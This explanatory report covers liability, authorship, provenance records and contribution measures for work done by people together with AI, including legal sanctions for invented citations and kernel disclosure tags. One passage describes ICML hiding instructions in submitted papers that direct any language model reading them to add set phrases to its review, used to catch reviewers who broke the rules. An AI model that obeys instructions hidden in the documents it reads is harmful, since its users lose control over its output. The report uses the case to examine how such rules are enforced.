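Under Article 13 of the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a European court made the same findings as the Florida jury, and we ignore the driver's settlement, the family and Angulo could claim all of their compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then have to pursue the driver for his share under national law. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom they are responsible, may reduce what the manufacturer owes.

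This protects victims from having to seek compensation from a driver or junior employee who has no money. It also means that a defendant's percentage of fault no longer determines who pays the victim, although it may still affect how the defendants divide the payment among themselves.

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Some guides give a date one day later because the original wording was "after 9 December", which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed to "after 8 December". Products already on sale stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). That exception could matter a great deal for models that change every few months.

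Software now explicitly counts as a product. The claimant has to prove that it was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Since outsiders can rarely show what went wrong inside a model, the directive helps them in two ways:

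- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

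Matthias's lift manufacturer could now rely much less on the excuse that the machine had changed itself. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability because a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software still under its control. Manufacturers still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, so part of the responsibility gap may remain.

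A deployer can also count as a manufacturer under the directive if it puts its own name on a product, or if it substantially modifies a product and then supplies it. A vendor that sells a writing tool under its own brand may therefore be liable even if another company built the underlying model. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can demand the full sum from any of them, and no contract term can take away that right.

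Its main limitation is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Someone who only loses money because a report was wrong has no claim under it. The preamble also says that information is not a product, so it is unclear whether a false sentence from a chatbot could count as a product defect.

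A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people prove fault in ordinary fault-based claims. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The official notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Someone whose loss falls outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely on national law and prove fault without that help.

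### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

The largest group of decisions about work that people and AI produce together concerns invented citations, because judges look up the cases that lawyers cite. The first famous one was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and a colleague signed the brief because the first lawyer was not admitted to that court. The colleague read it for style but checked none of the citations, and several of the cited cases did not exist. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed decisions that ChatGPT had also made up.

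Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He objected that the lawyers had not checked the cases and had kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it is well founded to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, so signing does not make them answerable for everything in it. The rule also normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees.

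Such cases are now common. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's count based on a public database, lists 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Judges and opponents have got better at spotting invented cases, so errors may have grown more slowly than decisions.

Courts often treat lawyers' conduct after an error is discovered as worse than the error itself. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 both for failing to verify an AI-drafted brief and for not being forthcoming about it. The Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that they blamed typographical mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was involved, but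 eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used it without authorisation. Having other people do the writing did not excuse the lawyers, because they had not checked the citations before filing.

When several lawyers work on one filing, judges sometimes penalize them differently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct but only two were fined. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. In Pennsylvania, a judge ordered one of two lawyers to pay $4,000 and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

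Other judges do not divide the amount owed among the lawyers. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports that two lawyers became jointly and severally liable for their opponents' $26,315.09 in legal fees, so the opponents could collect the whole sum from either lawyer. The court also imposed punitive fines.

A lawyer's false citations can also harm the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case in which the judge imposed a sanction for false citations that ended the case. The lawyer later had to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the problem, but a client who loses a case this way probably had no control over the brief.

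These decisions fit the control standard better than their language about signatures suggests. Looking up a case takes minutes, the signer has access to the databases, and after *Mata* no lawyer can plausibly claim not to know about the risk. The decisions are a weaker guide to errors that are hard to find, such as a subtle mistake in a statistical model, which a reasonable inquiry might well miss.

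### Why journals do not accept models as authors

Academic publishing has a similar rule about answering for the whole text. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, lets researchers use AI if they disclose it but does not let them list it as an author. COPE's reason is that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work", which Levy quotes and then disputes in *AI Authorship*.

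The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) also excludes models from authorship. It requires an author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped to draft or critically revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. A model can arguably meet the first two conditions, but the ICMJE rules it out because of the accountability condition. It holds the human authors responsible for any material that a model produced.

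Levy, a philosopher, replies that human authors also often fail this test. A co-author who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and the lead author may be unable to assess the data analysis. In some papers, nobody can answer for the whole. Since models already do work that would earn a person co-authorship, such as raising and answering objections to an argument, he finds it arbitrary to hold them to a standard that human authors often don't meet. He would still require papers to have some human authors.

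This is a good objection to the idea that every author can defend every sentence. It works less well against the ICMJE's condition, which asks authors to ensure that questions about any part of the work are properly investigated and resolved. A statistician who knows no chemistry can do that by finding the colleague who ran the experiment, pressing for an answer and, if necessary, asking the journal for a correction. A model could help with the investigation, but nobody can hold it to a promise to complete one. Levy is still right that an authors' list mixes two kinds of information, who did the work and who will answer for it, and that leaving a model out makes the list a less accurate record of who did the work.

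### Two rules for reviewers at ICML

Peer reviewers do not sign their reviews publicly, so conference organisers need another way to hold them to account. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran two policies side by side. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use a model to understand a paper and polish their wording, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review. The second policy's distinction is close to Ye's, between a reviewer who has an opinion and one who merely passes on a model's.

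To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers for any language model reading them to include particular phrases in its review. These phrases would expose a reviewer who gave the file to a model and pasted in its answer. The organisers then rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use a model but had used one anyway.

The trap provides strong evidence against the reviewers it catches, because the chosen phrases would very rarely appear by chance. But it misses anyone who rewrote the model's text, and it cannot show whether a reviewer had read the paper or agreed with the criticisms. The penalty also applied to co-authors who had no part in the review. This may deter people effectively, since researchers will watch each other more closely, but it is hard to defend if people should answer only for what they could control.

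### Owning part and answering for all

Copyright law divides up joint work for a different purpose, to decide who may stop others from copying it. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office took the position that only the human expression in AI-assisted works qualifies for protection. It treats steering, curation and editing differently from one another.

Steering a model with prompts usually doesn't give a person copyright in the output. The US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the expression in the output, even if they are detailed and revised many times. It had earlier refused to register an AI-generated image, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, unless the artist, Jason Allen, disclaimed the generated material, although Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts. This seems harsh on someone who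 steers a model precisely, and Khosrowi and colleagues' test for control would probably give Allen more credit.

Picking one output from several does not make someone its author, but copyright can protect a creative selection and arrangement of many elements. In 2023 the US Copyright Office decided that Kristina Kashtanova, who made the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* with an image generator, held copyright in the text she had written and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual generated images. Copyright can also protect edits made by hand if they are creative enough.

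The courts have agreed that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Stephen Thaler's attempt to register a picture with his AI system as the sole author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

A person can own the copyright in a tenth of a document and be answerable for all of it. Copyright depends on who created the expression, while responsibility for harm usually depends on who chose to publish it and what they should have checked first. A newspaper does not own a reader's letter because it printed it, but it can face a libel claim over what the letter says. Similarly, if someone is accused over a false passage they published, showing that a model wrote it helps to establish that they do not own the passage, but it is little defence because they still chose to publish it.

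### Claude's byline and OpenAI's

AI companies do not agree on how to sign work that their models largely produced. Quanta Magazine reported in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (November 2026) that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of mathematical work, while OpenAI signs papers as a company.

In O'Driscoll and McGreal's terms, Anthropic's practice names the designer and OpenAI's names the principal. Naming Claude gives readers more information about how the proof was produced, but nobody to hold to account unless a person or the company also takes responsibility. OpenAI's signature identifies an organisation that can issue a correction, but doesn't show what the model contributed or which employees chose the problem, guided the search and checked the result.

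Mathematics is a relatively safe field in which to try this, because if a computer has checked every step of a proof, readers do not have to trust the author about its correctness. Someone still has to answer for whether the formal statement matches the theorem the paper announces and whether the paper properly credits earlier work. No computer can verify a medical paper or a policy report in this way, so a model's name alone would be a poor substitute for a human signature. The sensible arrangement would be to list the model among the contributors and separately name a person who answers for the whole work.

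### What the tenants could claim

Europe's product rules would probably not help the tenants in the rent-subsidy case, because they have lost money and have not suffered harm to their health or property. They would need another claim, most likely that the city had been careless. Many legal systems make it hard to sue public bodies over policy decisions, and the tenants would also have to show that the false study changed the council's vote. In California, AB 316 would at least stop the city from arguing in its defense that the model acted on its own.

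If the claim succeeded, a court might divide the fault between the city and the vendor of the writing tool. The division of fault between the analyst and the manager would matter less to the tenants, because employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. It would matter mainly to the city, in deciding whom to discipline and what to change.

The lawyers' cases are the most useful guide for that decision. The manager resembles the colleague in *Mata*, who read for style and did not look anything up. A manager who received the report minutes before the deadline and immediately admitted that nobody had checked the study would be more like the third lawyer in Delaware. An analyst who responded to the first question by asking the model for a copy of the missing study, and then forwarded it, would be in much more trouble.

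## Keeping a record of who did what

On the day the false study appears, it is easy to tell whether the analyst or the model introduced it, but three months later it may be impossible. Even honest people may misremember, as Zindulka and colleagues found. A provenance record shows how an output came about and who or what made each change, but someone has to start keeping it before anything goes wrong.

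### What belongs in the record

The record starts with the instructions, which include the user's prompts and any standing instructions from the employer or vendor. It should identify the exact version of the model and its settings, because a writing tool may run on a different model next month. It should also include any documents or web pages the model retrieved, since they show whether a false claim came from a source. The record should keep every draft the model offered, including the rejected ones, and the edits that followed. It should also show what the reviewer saw, how long they spent on it, whether they approved it and why.

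Summaries are a poor substitute for the model's actual words. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose money. For most models, software took the last number in each reply as the rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so in 25 of 2,400 trials the software recorded a sum of money or another number from the explanation instead. Fourteen of these wrong values fell within the permitted range and looked normal. The researchers could correct all 25 because they had stored the replies word for word. But they had discarded any reply from which the software extracted nothing, so nobody can check those.

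The model's version is also harder to record than it sounds. Marks and Vollberg reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various providers. OpenRouter may route the same model name to different set-ups over time, and it does not report how much randomness it applied. A city that buys a writing tool from a vendor may know even less, unless the contract requires the vendor to log these details.

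### A log for the rent-subsidy report

Suppose the city's writing tool and approval system had kept a full log. One possible version of it would be:

| Time | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Tool starts with a dated model version and the vendor's standing instructions; citation checking is off | What the vendor and the city had set up before the analyst typed anything |
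| 14:04 | Analyst asks for a report on the rent subsidies and adds "make the case stronger" | What the analyst wanted |
| 14:05 | Model opens two city files and runs no web search; neither file mentions the study | Whether the false study came from a source |
| 14:06 | Model offers four drafts; drafts 2 and 4 cite the study | Whether the model introduced it, and whether another draft would have avoided it |
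| 14:15 | Analyst chooses draft 2 without opening drafts 3 and 4 | How real the choice was |
| 14:16–15:05 | Analyst changes a tenth of the words and leaves the citation alone | Whether the editing introduced it |
| 15:10 | Analyst sends the manager a PDF, without the other drafts or any mention of AI | What the manager could have known |
| 16:40–16:46 | Manager opens the PDF, follows no links and approves it | How much checking was possible |
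| 16:46 | Manager's reason for approval: "Fine to send" | What the manager claimed to have judged |

With this log, an investigator could quickly find that the model wrote the false citation, that two of the four drafts lacked it, and that the analyst never edited the sentence. They would still need to know how many other documents the manager had to approve that day, which the approval system's queue should show.

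Some of these entries are weaker evidence than they look. The manager may have read closely for six minutes or taken a phone call with the file open, and may have looked up a study on another device. The manager can also click "approve" without judging the work. It would help if the form had a space for the manager to write one sentence about what they had checked. The manager could lie or have a model write the sentence, but an investigator could compare a specific claim, such as "I looked up the main studies", with the other entries and ask the manager about it.

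A log also creates risks. If the analyst had pasted in tenants' names and incomes, the city would now hold a second copy of them. The city can reduce that risk by storing a reference to the original file, limiting who may open the log, and deleting it on a fixed date. Storing text costs very little, but somebody has to set up the system, protect it, and answer requests for access. Ye's suggestion to record only the most important judgments makes sense for a routine newsletter. For a report that could lead to people losing their housing support, it seems worth keeping all four drafts, especially since software can save them automatically.

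### Two papers that disclosed their use of AI

The easiest record to keep is a statement that the authors write at the end. In one sentence, Marks and Vollberg say that Claude helped to draft and edit "portions of the codebase and manuscript", and that they reviewed and verified everything and take full responsibility. This is more than many authors provide, but a reader who finds a mistake in the code cannot tell whether a person or the model wrote that part.

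Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) go much further in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, which tested three Claude models as reviewers of computer code. Their statement covers the work task by task. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic, drew the figures and drafted the manuscript. Claude models also classified the reviewers' comments, and the authors say that "no person checked these codes". AI agents followed written rules to label each piece of code as correct or wrong. Each of the three authors then checked 30 of the 90 cases, and the first author ruled on every proposed change.

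The most useful part is the admission of what nobody checked, because it lets a reader who doubts the paper see which results rest on people's judgment and which rest on a model's. Shen and colleagues also published each label before and after correction, with the rule that decided it. They offer the full transcripts only on request because these contain code they have no licence to redistribute.

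Both statements depend on the authors' honesty and memory. The agent drafted Shen and colleagues' manuscript, so it may also have drafted the statement about itself. People also have a reason to leave out what AI did, because readers often think less of work once they learn that AI helped with it.

### The Linux kernel's short-lived tag

Programmers can attach a disclosure to each change. Many people contribute code to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For several months, the project asked in its rules that anyone who used an AI tool add a line such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", which names the assistant, the model version and two analysis tools.

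In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had said what the information was for. Christian Brauner had suggested shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Jonathan Corbet (2026) circulated that version for comment and mentioned that at least one kernel maintainer, a person who accepts patches, was already deleting the tags.

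Others wanted the tag to be more informative. David Hildenbrand (2026) thought the extent of the AI's help mattered much more than the model's name. His suggested labels ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev had instructed his agent to list its tasks, as in "design, codegen, tests". Greg Kroah-Hartman, another maintainer, wanted to keep the requirement because it was already useful for many patches in his part of the kernel.

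Enforcement was the hardest problem. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a contributor can deny having used a model. The rule then penalizes contributors who admit using one, so they stop admitting it.

Linux maintainers dropped the requirement to declare AI-generated code at their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). They still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches rather than in the permanent log of changes. LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that when serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them.

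In an earlier discussion, Sasha Levin (2025) wrote that the person to blame is the one in the "Author" field. He was right about who answers for the code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to sign off on a patch and makes the human submitter take full responsibility for it. But a record is useful for more than assigning blame. If a model version turns out to make a dangerous mistake, maintainers will want to find every patch it helped to write. The full tag would have helped them do this, but "Assisted-by: LLM" would not, and a cover letter helps only if someone can find it years later.

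But a tag is of limited use for such a search if people often leave it out. In September 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, noted that the kernel already had a tag that could show whether it was. Counting the tagged patches could have given a minimum, but many contributors left the tag out, so the true number of AI-assisted patches might have been far higher.

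Torvalds has since provided a good example of what such a cover letter could say. When he posted code he had made with Anthropic's Claude Code, he said that the assistant wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers later found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, and they would have wanted to know that the assistant had written the tests as well as the implementation.

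A review record should also identify each person or AI system that reviewed the work. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel project now uses a Meta AI system to review code. "Reviewed" therefore no longer implies that a person looked at the code.

### Revision histories and DraftMarks

Word processors save old versions of a document, and some tools record every keystroke. A revision history can show that 800 words appeared at once, which suggests pasting, but not where the words came from. If someone retypes a chatbot's answer, the history will look as if they wrote it themselves. A talk at AI and the Liberal Arts (2026) criticised how these histories can become "proof" that students wrote their own essays.

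A writing tool with a built-in model can record more, because it handles both the prompts and the text. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) describes one that stores the prompts and how the writer used each response. Some policies also ask about ideas that a writer took from a response without using its words. Software cannot detect that, so the tool leaves room for the writer's judgment. Its designers meant it to help writers check and disclose their own AI use, not to help others enforce rules against them.

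*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a system in which suggestions stay grey until the writer deliberately accepts them. This makes the log precise, but accepted suggestions look like all the other text, so a manager who received the finished report couldn't tell them apart.

*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) draws the history of a text onto the finished version. Masking tape covers passages the AI generated, in layers if the writer prompted several times. A reader can peel back the top layer to see the earlier text. Eraser crumbs mark heavy revision. Georgia Tech's *This New Tool Makes AI’s Role in Student Writing Visible* adds that glue residue shows where the writer removed AI text, and smudges show where the AI changed the strength of an argument but not its content. Smudges would be helpful after a request like "make the case stronger".

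Siddiqui and colleagues tested DraftMarks on 70 people. Some read an essay with the marks, and the others saw the finished essay next to the full chat history. Those with the marks understood the writing process better and rated it as more transparent. Handing over a transcript is therefore a less effective disclosure than it seems, because readers struggle to connect the transcript to the text. But a reader can know how a passage was written and still not notice that it cites a study that does not exist. In the rent-subsidy report, tape would have covered the false citation, but the manager would still have had to look the study up.

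In an earlier study with 21 readers, teachers preferred detailed traces of the writing process, while academic reviewers wanted as little information about it as possible. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) warns that tools built for auditing may invite undue scrutiny of writers.

This objection is serious at work, where the person reading the record may also set the writer's pay. A keystroke log of the analyst's afternoon would include every pause and false start, and a manager could easily use it to measure speed. Workers who dislike this can open a chatbot on their own phone and retype the answer. The log would then show a person writing steadily without help, which is worse than no log because it is misleading. Employers would do better to record what the model produced and save a version of the work at each important step, leave out the keystrokes, and promise in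 writing not to use the log to assess performance. Some workers will still get around the log, but they will have less reason to.

### Lines of code, signed files and agents' actions

A tag like the kernel's covers a whole patch. Agent Trace, an open format that the makers of the coding tool Cursor published in early 2026, tracks contributions by file and line. It links a range of lines to the conversation that produced them and labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. This would let a programmer trace a faulty line to the prompt behind it, if somebody has kept the conversation. The format does not assess the quality of the code, and would not show whether a reviewer had understood it.

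Content credentials are signed statements attached to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for them. A statement can include which software made the file, what edits followed and whether AI generated the content. If anyone changes the file or the statement afterwards, the signature no longer matches, which reveals the tampering. With a signed PDF, the city could prove which version of the report the manager approved.

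A valid signature does not make the signed statement true or complete. An analyst who pasted a chatbot's text into a word processor and exported it would get a valid credential that did not mention the chatbot. Copying the words into an email also leaves the credential behind.

Signatures only work if they suit the way people pass work around. In April 2026 a contributor, Blake (2026), withdrew a proposal for an optional signed line in kernel patches. He had accepted that emailing patches and applying them to newer versions of the code would invalidate most signatures, even when nobody had done anything wrong.

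When a model works as an agent, searching the web, opening files and running commands by itself, the most informative record is a log of those actions. The log can show that the agent never opened a study it cited, but not why it acted as it did, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong. Agents also often work through a user's account, so the file history lists edits under the user's name that the user never saw. Giving each agent its own account fixes this. The log should be stored where neither the agent nor the people under investigation can change it.

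The methods would have left different traces of the false study in the rent-subsidy report, or of a faulty line if it had been a program:

| Method | What it would have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | That the analyst used a model, and perhaps for what | Which draft contained the study |
| Revision history | When the citation appeared | The prompts and the rejected drafts |
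| DraftMarks | That the citation came from the AI | Whether the manager checked it |
| Commit label | That a model helped with the change as a whole | Which lines it wrote |
| Agent Trace | Which conversation produced the faulty line | Whether anyone understood the line |
| C2PA credential | Which version the manager approved | Whether its claims were true |
| Agent activity log | Which files and pages the model opened | Why anyone accepted the result |

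The city could get most of the full log by combining saved drafts from the writing tool, the agent's activity log if there was one, and a signed copy of the approved version, but it would still have to ask the manager for reasons.

### Why products rarely show who did what

Few workplace products record this much. He and Do (2025), in *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, interviewed 12 people at one large multinational company who worked on products that people use to create things with AI, including coding assistants, a course-creation tool and data management tools. Some products carried only a general label, such as "assisted by" and the tool's name. Three of the 12 said their tools did not mark AI contributions at all, for reasons that included a lack of time and not knowing about any requirement.

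One obstacle was that software loses track of who did what when several people and a model keep revising the same material or move it between products. A leader of the course-creation tool said there was no good way to track contributions because users "can edit literally anything". A design lead on a data tool wanted to let users go back to an earlier AI suggestion but had no history of the changes.

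It was also hard to decide which contributions were important enough to mention. One participant described working out all the connections between ideas and then having AI put them into words, so that "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine". Another asked whether a chart was entirely AI-generated if the user had kept requesting features. These are good reasons not to reduce the process to a percentage on a label, but it is still worth keeping the prompts, which would show what the user had contributed.

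Some products had the information and removed it. One data tool used coloured dots to distinguish entries that the AI had filled in, entries that still needed review and entries that a user had approved. Only the people preparing the data could see the dots, and only while it was a draft, because the designers did not want to clutter the published table. The product could hide the dots from readers but keep them in storage, since they are most valuable after publication, when someone finds an error.

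Other participants worried that crediting the AI would be inappropriate once users had reviewed and revised its work and felt it was theirs. But users of one data tool wanted to see the name of the last human reviewer so they could ask that person for context. Showing that name would be an easy first step for many products, because it requires no judgment about how much the AI contributed.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

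The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in recruitment, in deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and as safety components in products such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. The requirements are most detailed for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't explicitly require most other high-risk systems to log who reviewed an output.

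Article 19 requires providers, usually the developers, to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments that postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

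Even after those dates, the Act would probably not require a log for the rent-subsidy report in a European city. It treats AI as high-risk when a city uses it to decide which tenants qualify for a subsidy, but generally not when the city uses it to draft a report on whether the subsidy should exist, even though the report could affect many more people.

A more relevant rule in the Act requires deployers to disclose when text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A city that relied on this exception would need some evidence of the review, and a log showing six minutes and the comment "Fine to send" would be fairly weak evidence.

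Six months is also too short for many disputes. Tenants might lose their subsidies at the start of the next financial year and learn about the false study months after that. Manufacturers have another reason to keep logs longer, because missing evidence can count against them under the EU's new product liability rules. A public body should probably keep the record for as long as anyone can challenge the decision, and then delete it.

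## Measuring each side's share of the content

An investigator who has the drafts, prompts and finished text can try to calculate how much each side contributed. The simplest methods count changed words. More complex ones estimate how much information the person supplied, or trace each requirement back to whoever introduced it. These methods can give very different figures for the same document, so it helps to know what each one measures.

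### Words and sentences changed

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's draft into the finished text. Anyone with both versions can compute it, but it exaggerates some changes. Swapping two paragraphs takes a few seconds but can count as hundreds of edits.

*Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) proposed a measure that handles moved text better than Levenshtein distance does. A compression program describes the edited version as a series of chunks, copying each from earlier text where it can, and the measure counts the extra chunks it needs. A moved paragraph adds little to the count because the program can copy it as one long chunk. In the paper's test, four accounting experts each corrected 200 answers from Claude 3 Sonnet,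 a model from early 2024, with reference material available. When the program could also copy from that material, the new measure's correlation with editing time was 0.81, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance.

Editing time still measures only effort. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports an experiment at 273 K when the real temperature was 298 K. Correcting this means replacing two digits, so the Levenshtein distance is 2. Rephrasing a thousand words of the same paper without changing their meaning would give a distance in the thousands. But 273 K is the freezing point of water and 298 K is the temperature of a warm room, so the two-digit error could prevent others from repeating the experiment.

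Fang and colleagues therefore give more weight to edits that change facts, methods or the direction of cause and effect. On logs of people revising AI suggestions, their measure had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance. Weighting the edits is a clear improvement, but the test still compares the measure with editing time, and an important correction, such as fixing a wrong temperature that someone happens to spot, can take five seconds.

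Another option is to compare sentences by meaning. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, uses two figures. Retention is the share of the AI draft's sentences whose theme survives in the experts' final version, and intervention is the share of the final version's sentences that have no counterpart in the draft. If 80 of a draft's 100 sentences survive, and 30 of the final version's 120 sentences are new, retention is 80% and intervention is 25%. These figures are easier to interpret than a count of characters, but an expert who changed "will rise" to "may rise" might get no credit, because the theme would be the same.

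All of these measures need the model's draft. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to do without it by training a model to estimate from the finished text which words an AI edited and how heavily. Its overall score is the share of the text that the AI edited multiplied by the intensity of the editing, so a light polish of 80% of a text, at an intensity of 0.25, scores the same as a complete rewrite of 20%. Anyone who uses such a score should ask for the share and the intensity separately, since a complete rewrite of the conclusions is a much bigger intervention than a light polish.

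### How well the prompt predicts the text

Counting edits gives a person no credit for what they put into the prompt. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a measure that does. It uses the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability p(y) of the whole text y. The less probable the text, the more information it contains:

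I(y) = −log p(y)

Next, they repeat the calculation with the person's input x in front of the model. A detailed prompt makes the text easier to predict, so the remaining information, I(y | x), is smaller. The human contribution φ is the share of the information that the input accounts for:

φ = I(x; y) / I(y) = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

For example, if a text contains 500 bits of information when the prompt is unknown and 125 when it is known, the prompt accounts for 375 of the 500 bits, and the human contribution is 75%. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

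To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 examples each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They asked models to polish the full text, or to write a new one from a summary, a title or a subject of a few words (they left out the subject for poems). Scores generally fell in that order, as they should. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, repeated the test on 30 news articles with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and got these averages:

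| What the person supplied | Average human contribution |
|---|---|
| The full article, for polishing | 85% |
| A summary | 71% |
| The title | 54% |
| The subject | 49% |

The order is sensible, but the last figure is strange, because someone who types a subject of a few words and gets back a whole news article has hardly done half the work. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) traces part of the problem to Xie and colleagues' comparison of the person's prompt with no prompt at all. Even the least detailed real request describes a task, so people get credit just for saying what they want.

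Xie and colleagues also checked their scores against human judgment. Three annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts and said which contained more human contribution, and the majority agreed with the measure 96% of the time. This is limited support for the measure, because every pair had scores that differed by more than 10 percentage points and the annotators were told to judge contribution by the share of information that came from the person. The result shows that the formula measures contribution well under that definition, but it doesn't show that people would choose the definition themselves.

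The score also changes when the person does nothing differently. It falls when the model writes a longer article from the same title, because the model has added more, and when the model runs on a more random setting. This is reasonable for a share of information, but an employee should not become less responsible for a report because the vendor increased the model's randomness.

Sharma and colleagues compare a document with what a model would write given only the task, such as a headline. Their method lists the facts in the document, has a model rewrite the document from those facts, and measures how predictable the result is to a model given only the headline. It then removes facts, starting with the least predictable, until the rewritten document is at least as predictable as the model's own attempt. The score is the share of facts removed. In a test on news articles, those written by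 people had a median score of 0.7, and those the model wrote from the same headlines had a median of 0.0. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back changed the scores little, which suggests that people who write in their own language and use a model to translate would still get credit for their content.

This is a better measure of originality, and it needs only the finished document and a description of the task. But surprising claims can be false. If a person put a made-up study in a report, the method would presumably count it as a valuable original contribution.

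### Eight random codes

Xie and colleagues tried to inflate their own score by adding instructions such as "Mimic human writing" to the prompts, and found little effect. Amin and colleagues succeeded by adding eight meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to a request that otherwise contained only a title, and asking the model to work them into the article. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average human contribution rose from 55% to 75%, more than people got for supplying a summary of the whole article.

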